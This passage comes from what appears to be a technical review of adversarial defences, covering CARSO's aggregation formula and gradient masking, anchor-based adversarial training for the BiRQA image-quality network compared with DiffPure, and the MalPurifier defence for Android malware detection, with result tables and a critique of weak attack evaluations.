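where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Ballarin and colleagues designed this to stop an attacker from taking over the answer through a single version. A very low score for the true class on one version can only remove that version's contribution, because $e^{s}$ is never negative.

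But the formula also produces extreme confidence. Suppose the true class scores 3 and the only other class scores 2 on all eight versions. Ordinary softmax on one version gives the wrong class a probability of 0.27, while this formula gives it about $10^{-44}$. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then practically zero, so an attack that uses this loss gets no useful direction for changing the input. The anti-adversary layer misled attacks in a similar way. AutoAttack also uses a loss based on ratios between score differences, which extreme confidence should affect less.

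Ballarin and colleagues checked for misleading gradients. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.95, almost the full brightness range, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 5%, worse than guessing. This shows that the attack works when nearly every change is allowed, but not that it finds the worst change at 8/255. A simple further test would be an attack that replaces the formula with a plain average of the scores. Until someone runs that test, CARSO's robust accuracies are best read as upper limits.

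### Scoring image quality

*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) compares the two defences on a different task. The BiRQA network takes an original picture and a distorted copy, and estimates how good the copy looks to people. An attacker might want to raise a poor picture's score, for example to win a benchmark for image-processing software.

Adversarial training is more complicated for networks that score picture quality than for classifiers. An attack doesn't change what a picture shows, but it makes the picture slightly worse, so the original quality score is no longer exactly right. Gushchin and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving half of the pictures in each batch clean, as *anchors*. If people rated the original version of an attacked picture between two anchors, training penalises the network for scoring the attacked version outside that range.

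They prove a limit on the network's error within a batch. Let $a$ be the largest error on an anchor, $b$ the largest gap between a picture's true score and the nearest anchor on either side, $R$ the range of scores and $L$ the largest penalty. Then

$$\text{error}\;\le\; a+b+RL .$$

With $a=0.1$, $b=0.25$ and $L=0.01$, the error is at most 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 10. This bound covers the attacked pictures used in training but, unlike the bounds in A5, isn't a certificate against every attack.

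The comparison with DiffPure used sets of two distorted copies, where people had chosen the one closer to the original. The table shows how often the network agreed with them, in per cent, at a budget of 8/255. Parsimonious and Square are attacks that need no gradients:

| | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack | Parsimonious | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRQA alone | 79.4 | 40.5 | 37.6 | 57.4 | 57.1 |
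| BiRQA behind DiffPure | 74.1 | 52.2 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| BiRQA, adversarially trained | 78.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 |

Adversarial training did better than DiffPure on clean images and against six of the seven attacks in the full test, though its lead was under two points for three of those six. DiffPure did better against Square. Gushchin and colleagues attribute this to how little Square's changes resemble the PGD attacks used in training.

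Gushchin and colleagues don't state whether their attacks accounted for DiffPure. If they didn't, attacks that did would only increase adversarial training's lead, so the conclusion holds either way. The conclusion may not carry over to classification, though. DiffPure removes noise and redraws fine detail, and both noise and detail are among the things a quality score measures. That probably explains why DiffPure reduces clean accuracy more than adversarial training does here.

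Training took 105 minutes for the ordinary network and 259 for the adversarially trained one. For LPIPS, an older quality network, ordinary training took 46 minutes and adversarial training took 339.

### Detecting Android malware

Purification outperformed adversarial training by a wide margin in *MalPurifier* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The study's classifier decides whether an Android app is malicious based on 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a particular permission or calls a particular system function. An attacker can add features without changing what the app does, for example by requesting a permission the app never uses or placing function calls in code that never runs.

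MalPurifier is an autoencoder that rewrites an app's feature list before the detector receives it. It trains on attacks that target only the detector and range in strength from no change to very strong. For harmless apps, training randomly flips about one feature in a thousand, so that the purifier learns not to make them look malicious. The loss gives equal weight to the difference between the restored and original lists and to the difference in the detector's internal activations, combining the ideas behind APE-GAN and HGD.

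The table gives results for Drebin, a standard collection of apps. Overall accuracy covers harmless and malicious apps without an attack, and the next three columns give the share of attacked malware that each system detected, in per cent. BCA changes one feature at a time, the next attack is a version of PGD that limits the total change, and MaxMA combines several kinds of PGD. PAD-SMA adds a second, adversarially trained network that looks for signs of an attack:

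| | Overall accuracy | BCA | PGD, total change | MaxMA | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 592 |
| Adversarial training | 95.8 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 45.8 | 1,341 |
| PAD-SMA | 97.9 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 21,627 |
| MalPurifier | 97.0 | 90.9 | 99.7 | 95.1 | 750 |

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues tried 17 attacks on Drebin, describing them all as attacks by someone who knows the complete defence, and MalPurifier had the highest score against every one. But the attacks on MalPurifier hardly worked. Without any attack, it detected 95.1% of the test malware. Eleven attacks left that figure unchanged, four raised it, in one case to 100%, and two lowered it to 90.9%. An attacker can always leave the malware as it is, so a competent attack should never make it easier to detect.

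A likely reason is that the AutoAttack attacks never took the purifier into account. For MalPurifier and four rival defences, the version that supposedly targeted the whole defence gave exactly the same figures as the version computed against the detector alone, on each of two collections of apps.

Malware detection may still suit purifiers better than image classification does. There are only two classes, and nobody disguises a harmless app as malware. A purifier can therefore use signs of tampering as evidence that an app is malicious, which would explain why some attacks raised the detection rate. When photographs fall into ten classes, signs of tampering don't show which class is correct. An attack that followed the gradient through both networks and kept the unmodified app whenever it found nothing better would show how much of MalPurifier's lead is real.
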